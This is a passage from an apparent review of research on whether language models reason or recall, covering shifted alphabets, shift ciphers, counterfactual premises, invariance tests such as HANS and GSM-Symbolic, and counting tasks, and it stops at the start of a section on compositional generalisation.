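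Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or by replacing the letters with a made-up sequence of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became stranger, and worst with symbols. This contrast was weaker on harder problems, which might also reverse the second string or double its letters. With three such complications, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%, which left little room for either score to drop further.

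Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in a 2024 preprint, later published as *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025). They accepted that the models did badly but attributed this to poor counting. They argued that solving a problem in a shuffled alphabet requires converting each letter into its position, which takes accurate counting, a known weakness of language models.

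Suppose b f z t becomes b f z n, and the solver has to change p d i c in the same way. In the shuffled alphabet, b, f, z and t are letters 6 to 9 and n is letter 10, so the last letter has moved up one place. P, d, i and c are letters 21 to 24, and letter 25 is s, so the answer is p d i s.

When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it wrote programs to look up the letters' positions in the shuffled alphabet, without any hint that positions mattered. Its accuracy rose from 21.7% to about human level. The same system scored 22.5% when told not to run code, so the code made the difference. A chain of thought helped a little but left GPT-4 well below people. They also tested the suspected weak step by itself, asking GPT-4 for the distance between two letters of the shuffled alphabet. It was right only 10.8% of the time, even though every distance was between −2 and 2.

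Lewis and Mitchell objected that these problems don't require letter positions. A solver can look along the printed alphabet and see that n follows t and s follows c. GPT-4 seemed able to do this, since it named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time.

Lewis and Mitchell also had evidence from digit matrices, which have no shuffled list to count along. In these problems, the solver fills in the missing cell of a grid of digits. The original problems always left out the bottom-right cell. When they moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose slightly, from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 correctly said where the gap was nine times out of nine.

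The two findings about GPT-4 and the alphabet look inconsistent, probably because they concern different skills (the two teams also used different versions of the model). A model can answer "what comes after t?" by finding t in the prompt and copying the next letter. Finding the distance from t to n is harder, because the question doesn't indicate where to look. An analogy requires something like this harder skill first, since the solver has to notice that n comes just after t before it has any reason to look for the letter after c. So Webb and colleagues seem right that GPT-4 was failing at a step before the analogy, although "counting" is an odd name for noticing that two letters are adjacent. Their explanation doesn't cover the moved gap in the digit matrices.

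In the code experiment, GPT-4 could find the rule and apply it once the letters had become numbers, so its failure without code doesn't show that it was unable to draw analogies. But counting upwards is very familiar, so the program had turned a strange problem into an ordinary one. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that people also solve strange problems by recasting them as familiar ones and that the model came up with the translation unprompted. Both points are fair, but they leave open whether GPT-4 had a way of handling sequences that did not depend on the usual order. Lewis and Mitchell's results suggest that its unaided method did depend on it.

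The gap between people and models persisted after GPT-4. Stevenson et al. (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, gave letter-string problems to children, adults and several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024. The problems used the Latin alphabet first, then the Greek one and then a list of symbols. Children and adults carried the skill over easily, but the models did not.

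Counting has since become much less of an obstacle. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six newer models on counting letters, and they were correct 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with it. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. The test had only five items, and counting letters is not quite the same as finding positions in a list. Still, if counting was what held GPT-4 back, models like these should be able to solve analogies in a shuffled alphabet without running code.

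In visual puzzles, too, it is hard to tell whether a model lacks a minor skill or the main one. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) concludes that models given such puzzles as images fail mainly because they misread the picture.

### Shift ciphers

In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, wrapping from Z back to A. A shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW, and the reader recovers CAT by moving each letter back three places. Ciphers are useful here because the familiar shifts are not always the easy ones. A shift of 13 is by far the most common online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, but it also takes the most steps to undo. A reader can undo a shift of 25 by moving each letter forward one place instead of back 25, so every shift other than 13 takes fewer than 13 steps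 per letter.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used this to separate three influences on a model's accuracy. If the model relies on memory, accuracy should jump at a shift of 13. If it works through the alphabet step by step and sometimes makes mistakes, accuracy should fall as the number of steps grows, then recover as the shift approaches 25. For example, with seven-letter words and a 99% chance of getting each step right, accuracy would be 93% at a shift of 1, 43% at 12, 40% at 13 and 93% at 25. If the model favours likely text, it should decode real words better than nonsense, whatever the shift.

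GPT-4 showed all three patterns. It scored zero on most shifts when it had to answer at once, and averaged 32% when it wrote out the letters one at a time. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and rose again towards 25. At 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of common words such as "mariner" but only 26% of nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw".

The researchers also compared the letters that GPT-4 wrote out with its final answers, for 100 words of each kind:

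| | Common words, shift 4 | Common words, shift 13 | Nonsense, shift 4 | Nonsense, shift 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters right, answer right | 19 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Letters right, answer wrong | 7 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Letters wrong, answer right | 34 | 55 | 1 | 19 |
| Letters wrong, answer wrong | 40 | 29 | 78 | 65 |

With common words, GPT-4 wrote out all the letters correctly 26 times at a shift of 4 and 16 times at a shift of 13, a change in the direction we would expect from slips. But it gave more correct answers at 13, and 55 of those 70 came after incorrect letters. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13 GPT-4 could also go straight from the coded word to the answer, which let it answer correctly even when its working was wrong. At a shift of 4 it had less help of this kind, though it could often guess a common word from letters that were nearly right.

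Accuracy may also jump at 13 because moving 13 places forward or back leads to the same letter, so going the wrong way, as GPT-4 often did at large shifts, does no harm. That symmetry could make the written letters more accurate at 13, but it can't explain correct answers that follow incorrect letters.

GPT-4 was nearly perfect on a version of the task that used sequences of numbers instead of letters. So it could do the arithmetic but had trouble doing the same thing with the alphabet, much as in the letter-string analogies.

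The ciphers show that the interpretation of a drop under altered rules depends heavily on which two conditions an experimenter compares. A drop in performance between a shift of 13 and a shift of 12 mostly reflects the loss of help from memory, because the number of steps hardly changes. A drop between a shift of 1 and a shift of 12 reflects both that loss and the many added steps, since a shift of 1 is both easy and common.

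OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model with extra training to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it for habits left over from training on next-token prediction, which they call "embers of autoregression". On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% when the correct answer was least probable to 92% when it was most probable.

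The effect of rare rules had become harder to see with o1, which did about as well at the rare version of five tasks as at the common one. It scored 99.9% when it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word and 100% when it used the first. But scores that close to 100% leave little room for a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the hidden text was less probable, it decoded a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places better than one that shifts by 12. On ciphers and acronyms, o1 also used far more tokens for the rare version, even where its accuracy was the same. An unfamiliar rule may therefore make a reasoning model do more work without lowering its accuracy.

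Later studies found the same patterns in other models. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of GPT-4o favouring probable text. The model had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe". Its step-by-step working was correct, but its final answer was "ranker zlmqwe".

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a way of generating prompts that spell out a strategy for the whole task. The prompts helped most on uncommon shifts, perhaps because they explained how to wrap round the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at its low setting. Better instructions can therefore recover some of the accuracy that models lose on uncommon shifts, as worked examples did for GPT-4 in base 9.

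Relying on memory can also do harm when the rule is rare. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scored chains of thought for how much they drew on memorised text. Correct answers had a higher average score than wrong ones on common versions of tasks (0.392 against 0.356), but a lower one on rare versions (0.443 against 0.468). The differences are small, but they are consistent with memorised text helping a model under the usual rules and misleading it under unusual ones.

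### Premises that contradict what a model knows

Some altered rules require a model to set aside a fact. For example, a model might be asked which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The correct answer is Italy, which requires dropping one fact (Paris is in France) while keeping another (the tower is in Paris). *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) describes two errors. A model can ignore the premise and answer France, or it can apply a premise too broadly, for instance by putting the Eiffel Tower in Canada because a question supposed that New York was in Canada.

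GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions that each followed a premise about causes, so guessing would score 50%. Both models scored 90% or more when the premise agreed with common knowledge. When the premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, they scored 60 to 75%. When it contradicted common knowledge, they scored close to 50%.

That last result probably overstates the problem. One question asks whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti, on the assumption that heavy rain makes deserts expand. The expected answer is yes, because a larger desert would promote cactus growth. A careful reader might still say no, because heavy rain is bad for cacti and the prompt invited the models to go beyond the given context. Without scores from people, it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the questions rather than the models. GPT-5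 did much better when the changed rule was a number base, which leaves no room for dispute about the right answer.

Yamin and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, until the models could combine two facts they had never seen together. They then trained the models further on questions with false premises. The models soon learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned, which worked when the premise supplied the answer, as Italy does in the Paris question, but failed when the premise was irrelevant. The models never learned to ignore irrelevant premises, although these made up a third of the extra training.

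A different kind of extra training, without false premises, went smoothly and ended at 100% accuracy, so further training was not harmful in itself. When the researchers mixed false premises into the original training instead, accuracy approached 100% on every kind of question. A transformer can therefore learn when to set a fact aside, but whether it does depends on its training. Yamin and colleagues suspect that commercial models tend instead to ignore premises, because their developers train them to be factual.

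Unfamiliar content can lower a score even when it contradicts nothing. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote twelve questions about each. They turned each text into a template and filled in invented names, dates and numbers to make ten fictitious versions. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if a text mentions fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the replacement numbers also have to add up. The fictitious versions called for the same reasoning as the original.

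All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. The average loss was between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% across all questions, which means it made 1.78 times as many errors.

A model that simply repeated stored facts would have answered questions about the fictitious documents with the real names and dates. The models rarely did this. Only 1.0 to 3.2% of their wrong answers to the reasoning questions matched the real-world fact, depending on the model. The models therefore used the documents, but they still did better when the documents matched stored facts.

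It is unclear whether the models' scores fell because their reasoning suffered. Some questions only required the model to find a detail stated in the text. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points on those and 8.0 on the reasoning questions, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 on both. For these two models, unfamiliar names seem to have made the documents harder to use, even for finding stated details. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results fit the reasoning explanation better. It lost 7.8 points on reasoning questions and 3.1 on the others, and the 3.1-point loss could be due to chance.

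Tighidet and colleagues then replaced only some of the details with invented ones. Accuracy fell as the share of invented details rose to about half, and partly recovered as it rose further. A half-real document contains false claims about people and places the model learned about in training, whereas a wholly fictitious one doesn't. The dip in the middle therefore suggests that contradiction itself lowers accuracy, in addition to the effect of unfamiliarity. More reasoning did not remove the gap between real and fictitious documents. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at high effort, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

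### Whether people do worse too

If people who know a general method also do worse under strange rules, a drop is weak evidence that a model lacks one. People do worse in some cases. Lampinen and colleagues kept the logical structure of problems the same and changed the content, according to a summary by EurekAlert!, a science news service. Both people and models generally reasoned more accurately when the content fitted what they already believed.

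People's performance was steadier in the letter-string experiments, but only on easy problems. Lewis and Mitchell's participants coped with symbols on the simplest problems but did much worse with them when a problem had one more complication. In the 2024 preprint by Webb and colleagues, people also did worse when the jump was two letters instead of one.

A fair comparison gives people and models the same help. Hodel and West gave their students an extra example to introduce the shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell showed people a sample problem and its solution, paid them, and checked that they were paying attention. The models got a short prompt without a worked example. This may not have mattered much, because Lewis and Mitchell also tried a prompt modelled on the instructions for people, including a solved example, and the models did worse with it.

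The difference in working time looks more serious. People had 20 to 30 minutes for 14 problems and could think each one through, while the models had to answer without a chain of thought because the researchers cut off their responses at the first closing bracket. The researchers did this to match the original study, and left longer reasoning for later work. In the code experiment, a chain of thought narrowed the gap without closing it, so the cut-off probably explains only some of the difference.

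Even a fair comparison with human scores has limited use. Hodel and West point out that adults would probably beat children at these problems, yet nobody would conclude that children can't reason by analogy. In their view, the human scores only confirm that the altered problems are reasonable. That matters because a problem most people fail can hardly show that a model lacks a human ability. But a change that is trivial for people can still be hard for a model because of something other than reasoning, such as how its input text is split into tokens.

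### Extrapolation guided by the prompt

A model could also be doing something between reciting and following a general method. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, argue that language models solve problems by extending patterns from their training data, and that the prompt determines which patterns they use. They call this "context-directed extrapolation". In one example, a version of Llama 3 not trained to follow instructions continues the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" with 12. Like the sums in the prompt, this answer is one too high, so the model can't have got it from a table of sums. But addition is very familiar, and adding one more is a small extension.

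On this view, scores drop under altered rules because the training data contain fewer relevant patterns. That fits much of the evidence. GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9, and better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 12. Worked examples helped it a great deal in base 9, as we would expect if examples point a model towards the right pattern.

The view is hard to test because it can fit almost any result: a failure could mean that the relevant patterns were weak, and a success that the prompt matched a strong one. Bonial and colleagues do say that a model would count against their view if it kept applying what it knew to new problems in a test that ruled out help from patterns in its training data. Running that test requires knowing what was in the training data, which outsiders don't know for the leading commercial models. Bonial and colleagues' evidence that models can't apply knowledge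 this way also relies on the altered-rule scores of GPT-4 and other 2023 models, and several of those gaps have since narrowed.

Their account also doesn't establish which method a model uses. A model that had learned to carry from millions of written sums, and then followed an instruction to carry at nine instead of ten, would be both extending a pattern from its training data and using an algorithm.

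## Changing details that should not matter

Altered rules change the right answer and often the difficulty. An experimenter can instead keep the rules and change something that a sound procedure would ignore. Carrying digits works the same way whatever is being counted, so replacing apples with lorries in an addition problem should not affect accuracy. Researchers call this an invariance test. The change is a *surface perturbation*, an edit to names, numbers, wording or content that leaves the required procedure the same.

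### Sentences built to mislead a heuristic

One of the clearest tests of this kind exposed BERT's habit of answering yes whenever the second of two sentences used only words from the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had learned three such heuristics, and wrote pairs on which each one fails:

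| Answer yes if the second sentence... | A pair on which this is wrong |
|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| is an unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

The researchers had reason to expect these heuristics, because the usual training data supported them. In MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, 2,158 pairs fitted the word-overlap rule and only 261 contradicted it.

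The test set, HANS, has 10,000 sentence pairs for each heuristic. The heuristic gives the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the rest. The sentences are all plausible, so a system can't reject a pair just because it describes something absurd, such as a book reading a student.

Four systems trained on MNLI took the test, including BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test questions. All four were almost always right on the pairs where the heuristics work, but they mostly scored below 10% on the pairs where the heuristics fail, compared with 50% for guessing.

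Scores this far below chance are much stronger evidence than an ordinary drop. A fall from 84% to 50% could mean that the system was guessing, that the sentences were unfamiliar, or that it often slipped. None of these would push a score close to zero. To get nearly everything wrong on a yes-or-no test, a system has to rely on something that consistently gives the wrong answer. Suppose a system has a sound procedure but slips on a quarter of the pairs. It would get ten misleading pairs in a row wrong about one time in a million, whereas a system that uses the word-overlap rule would get all ten wrong every time.

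It also matters that HANS separates the two halves. Here are three imaginary systems and the 95 people whom McCoy and colleagues recruited online, with scores in per cent:

| | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the word-overlap rule | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Guesses | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Sound procedure, slips on a quarter of pairs | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| People | 75 | 77 | 76 |

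The overall score doesn't show whether a system used the heuristic or guessed. People found the test fairly hard (though three linguists scored 97%), but they made about as many errors on one half as on the other, so these heuristics probably didn't cause those errors.

One of the four systems ignores word order by design, so it could not have told "the judge called the lawyer" from "the lawyer called the judge". Its scores show the pattern produced by a system that certainly lacks the right procedure. BERT's scores matched that pattern less closely. It scored 0% when subject and object simply changed places, but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", so it seems to have had some other rules as well.

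The failures came more from the training data than from any inability to learn. After extra training on 30,000 pairs like those in HANS, most of the systems did very well on HANS. But BERT sometimes failed on sentence types that the researchers had left out of this training. In one case, the training included passive sentences where the answer was no but none where it was yes, and BERT scored 0% on the missing kind. It had probably learned another heuristic, that a passive first sentence means the answer is no.

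HANS is limited because someone has to guess the heuristic before writing the questions. Most later tests instead change a problem in some general way to see how a system responds.

### What recall predicts for each kind of edit

Many of these tests use school mathematics problems. Take this one: Ana buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 4, so how many are left? The answer is 32. An experimenter can edit the problem in several ways, and they catch different faults:

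| Edit | Right answer | Recall of the stored answer | Using every number in the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana becomes Ben, or the wording changes | 32 | 32, if recall tolerates new wording | 32 |
| 3 boxes become 5 | 56 | 32 | 56 |
| "6 of the eggs are brown" is added | 32 | 32, if recall tolerates new wording | 26, if it subtracts the 6 |

A system that recalls answers can pass both edits that leave the answer at 32. Changing a number exposes the recall if the system still answers 32; a different wrong answer could have another cause. A system that uses every number in its calculation passes when the numbers change but fails when the problem adds an irrelevant one, such as how many eggs are brown.

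In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on school problems in 11 languages. They picked the problems that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts without writing any working, since those answers were the most likely to come from memory. Then they changed one number in each problem and checked whether the model still gave the original answer.

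In English, the models gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 27 to 32% of the edited problems when they answered without written working, and on 16 to 25% when they wrote it out. These figures overestimate recall, because about a tenth of the edits did not change the answer. Recall therefore probably explains only a minority of the original successes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly worked out new solutions. This goes slightly beyond the match rates, which show that the models responded to the new number but not that they got the new answer right.

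Liu and colleagues also paraphrased the problems. In English, the models still solved 70 to 86% of them without writing out their working, and 99 to 100% when they did. The team counts this as evidence against memorisation, but it seems weak, because a model could recall a memorised answer even when the wording changes.

The drop from 100% to 70–86% isn't good evidence of fragility either. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Such a problem could easily be selected by luck, and the model could then fail it the second time even if the wording were unchanged.

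### A hundred problems, fifty versions each

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. Developers have used it for years to compare models, so copies may well have ended up in training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with slots for names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 sets of 100 problems, then tested 25 models on these sets. The prompt included eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their reasoning.

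Models generally did worse on the new versions, though the drop was negligible for some, including GPT-4o. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the model's scores on the 50 new sets. Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into training data, and more broadly that models match patterns from training instead of reasoning formally.

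They also found it striking that scores varied so much between sets, but the gap of more than 12 points between Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets is no more than chance would produce. Gemma2-9B averaged about 79%, and a system with a 79% chance of solving each problem would have scores with a standard deviation of about 4 points on sets of 100. The best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart. Any system that makes occasional slips will show some spread, so the spread adds little to what the average shows.

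In another experiment, the researchers added clauses that did affect the answer, such as a further discount on a long phone call. Accuracy fell with each addition. The longer problems require more work, so this experiment doesn't test invariance.

### The re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment on 20 of the models, all open and with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to test whether the drops were larger than chance would explain.

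The 5,000 new versions look like plenty of data, but they come from only 100 templates, and versions of the same problem tend to be easy or hard together. If a model can't do one problem, it may fail all 51 versions of it, and those failures shouldn't count as 51 separate pieces of evidence. A *mixed-effects model* is a statistical method that deals with this. It gives every template its own level of difficulty, then estimates how much worse the model does on new versions once those levels are taken into account:

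log odds of a right answer = overall level + ease of this template + effect of being a new version

The main quantity of interest is the effect of being a new version, which is the same for all templates. To measure its uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and re-estimated the effect. They did this 2,000 times for each model. They counted the effect as statistically significant if it almost always had the same sign.

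The effect was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. Testing 20 models at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive even if there were no effect. After a standard correction for multiple tests, the effect remained significant only for Microsoft's phi-2, which fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

This weakens the claim that the drop is universal, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models had no drop, because a real loss of five points is hard to detect with only 100 original problems. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. That consistency is some evidence of a general drop, but weaker evidence than it seems, because every model took the same 100 originals. If those happened to contain easier numbers, all the models would appear to do worse on the new versions.

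The new versions contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range of numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each problem. A problem with the numbers 44 and 58 gets 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 gets 5.4. When they included this measure in the statistical model, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

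For two of those four models, the adjustment barely changed the estimate. A new version multiplied gemma-2b's odds of a right answer by 0.42 before the adjustment and 0.49 after it, and gemma-7b-it's by 0.50 before and 0.58 after. Larger numbers explain only a little of the drop in these two models, and the estimates were uncertain to begin with. Larger numbers explain more of the drop in Phi-3.5-mini, where the figure went from 0.33 to 0.59.

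Długosz and colleagues then changed the prompt for the eight models, with different results for each:

| Model | What happened | Their suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | The drop remained with reworded examples but disappeared when the model wrote code | Weak arithmetic |
| gemma-2b | The drop remained with reworded examples but disappeared when the model listed the quantities first | Losing track of which number belongs to what |
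| gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B | The drop appeared only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not explain it | Reliance on learned patterns |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | Accuracy collapsed with reworded examples, and many answers were blank | Trouble following a format while solving a problem |

The explanation for phi-2 is the most convincing. When it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, it scored 63.0% on the original problems and 66.6% on the new versions. This suggests that it could set up the problems with new numbers, and that its drop in accuracy, the largest in the study, came mostly from arithmetic errors rather than memorisation.

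The evidence from gemma-2b is weaker. With reworded examples, it scored 21.0% on the original problems and 10.9% on the new versions. When it listed the quantities first, it scored 12.0% and 14.5%. The gap closed mainly because the model did worse on the originals, and with 100 problems, some of that could be chance. Długosz and colleagues treat these explanations as hypotheses to be checked against the models' internal workings.

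### Five small kiwis

The best-known result in *GSM-Symbolic*, which the re-evaluation did not cover, came from adding irrelevant information to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

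Every model that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did worse with clauses like this. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, became considerably less accurate. Larger numbers in the problems can't easily explain drops of that size.

As with HANS, the kind of error is informative. Random slips or recall of an old answer would rarely lead two models to 185. Both models did the arithmetic correctly but included a step the problem didn't call for. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the same kind of error with other words. For example, models multiplied whenever a problem mentioned a discount. They suspect that models learned this from training problems in which every detail matters. A pupil used to such problems might make the same mistake, so the error may partly reflect a guess about what the question-setter wanted.

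Examples in the prompt helped surprisingly little. The researchers showed models eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the irrelevant clause, which should have made the right steps obvious. Some weaker models improved a lot, but others hardly changed. Eight solved problems that each contained an irrelevant clause didn't help Llama3-8B either.

### What newer models can ignore

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, went back to the same 100 original problems and altered them in 4,473 ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Except in the first row, heavily altered problems count for more:

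| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrased | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| New layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

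OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, stayed within three points of their usual accuracy under every change except conflicting instructions. That includes added irrelevant sentences, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 21 points. These sentences only had to be on topic and irrelevant, whereas the small kiwis could easily be mistaken for something to subtract, so this isn't quite a retest of the 2024 result.

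These scores also can't rule out memorisation, because all of the edits kept the original numbers and answer. A model that had memorised the answers to the 100 problems, and could recognise the problems when they were reworded, would have passed too.

Golsefid also included problems with no valid answer. When essential information was missing, the models detected this 92 to 95% of the time. When a premise was impossible, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini detected it only 7 to 8% of the time. In most other cases, they did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, detected impossible premises 47% of the time. A model can therefore do well on invariance tests and still ignore details that matter. HANS addresses this by including pairs where a small change in wording reverses the answer.

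### Counting cities and chemicals

Word problems mix reading, planning and arithmetic, so it is hard to tell which of these a change has affected. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) uses a much simpler task. In its test, WhatCounts, a model has to count the items in a list. Each list contains one type of item: addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols. Vertical bars separate the items, there are no duplicates, and every item should be included in the count. The lists range from 7 to 650 items, with 20 lists of each type in each of four length ranges.

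Only one of the four models showed the headline result, a variation in accuracy of more than 40 points depending on what the model was counting. The gap between the best and worst types was about 41 points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2.

The smaller gaps may be due to chance. With 80 lists of each type, a model equally good at all six types could still show an average gap of up to about 14 points between its highest- and lowest-scoring types. The gaps for o3 and Claude are probably too large to be due to chance.

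Ríos-García and colleagues ran several controls to find out where the gaps came from:

- **Naming the separator.** Telling the models that vertical bars separated the items left the gap at 40 points for o3 and 24 for Claude.
- **Marking the items.** Putting tags around every item in the list also made almost no difference to those two models.
- **Asking for the tags.** When the models had to add the tags themselves, all except o3 did better than they had at counting. They could usually find the items even when they couldn't count them.
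- **Equalising the tokens.** Lists with the same number of tokens still produced gaps of more than 25 points in every model.

The last control is of limited help because equalising the tokens makes the lists very unequal in length, and length affects counting. A chemical name takes about 41 tokens on average and a city about 3, so a list of 1,000 tokens holds roughly 24 chemicals or 300 cities. A better argument against token length is that symbols, the shortest items, were sometimes hard to count, while the longer phone numbers were easier.

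Another control raises doubts about whether meaning was responsible. The researchers shuffled the tokens inside each item, turning the items into nonsense. This changed the models' accuracy, but when the prompt also named the separator, the results were similar to those for ordinary lists. The models may therefore be sensitive to which tokens the items contain, regardless of what the items mean.

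### Does uneven accuracy rule out an algorithm?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that language models approximate algorithms rather than implement them, because a real counting algorithm would work equally well for cities and chemicals. That is true if the algorithm is carried out perfectly, but not necessarily if it is carried out with mistakes, since the chance of a mistake can depend on the content. A person would probably lose their place more often when counting a hundred chemical names than a hundred cities, even while using the same method.

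A small difference in the error rate per item can produce a large gap in accuracy on whole lists. If a model miscounts one city in a thousand and eight chemicals in a thousand, and any miscount makes the total wrong, it gets 90% of 100-city lists right but only 45% of 100-chemical lists. So the gaps alone can't show whether a model is using a heuristic or an algorithm with more slips on some kinds of item than others.

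Wrong answers are more useful for telling whether a model counted or estimated. Someone who counts item by item and slips once or twice will be off by one or two, and about a tenth of their wrong answers will be multiples of ten by chance. In early trials of WhatCounts, more than half of every model's wrong answers were multiples of ten, and for some models nearly all were. This strongly suggests that the models were often estimating instead of counting.

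The models may not have estimated every time. A model might count properly when a list is short or easy to follow and give a round number when it isn't, with the type of item affecting when it switches. This would explain both the gaps and the round numbers, and would mean that the same model sometimes used an algorithm and sometimes a heuristic. To test this, researchers could check separately for each item type and list length whether wrong answers fall close to the true count or on round numbers.

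Raising o3's reasoning effort barely changed its accuracy, and the gap between types of item tended to grow. In a final experiment, three of the models could write and run Python code. Their accuracy rose, but the gap grew too. Python counts any list perfectly once the list is in the program, whether the items are chemicals or cities, so where the models used it, the remaining differences must have come from something else, such as mistakes in copying the list into the code.

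## Combining familiar parts in new ways

An experimenter can also keep the rules and individual steps the same and change only which parts appear together. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" can understand "brown cat" the first time they hear it. In a 1988 critique of neural networks as models of the mind, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the networks lack this ability. Researchers now call this ability *compositional generalization*, meaning success on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training.

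To test whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways, the experimenter lists the parts and the ways they can combine, then removes every example of certain combinations from the training data. Each part must still appear in the remaining examples. After training, the experimenter compares the model's score on the held-out combinations with its score on ordinary unseen examples. The second score shows whether the model learned the task at all.

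A table of stored answers has no entry for a combination held out of training, while a general procedure should handle it as easily as any other. A bag of heuristics may succeed or fail, depending on whether its rules apply to single parts or to particular combinations.

### Learning to "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands in simplified English, made from 13 words, and a network has to turn each command into a sequence of actions. In one version, "jump" appears in training only by itself:

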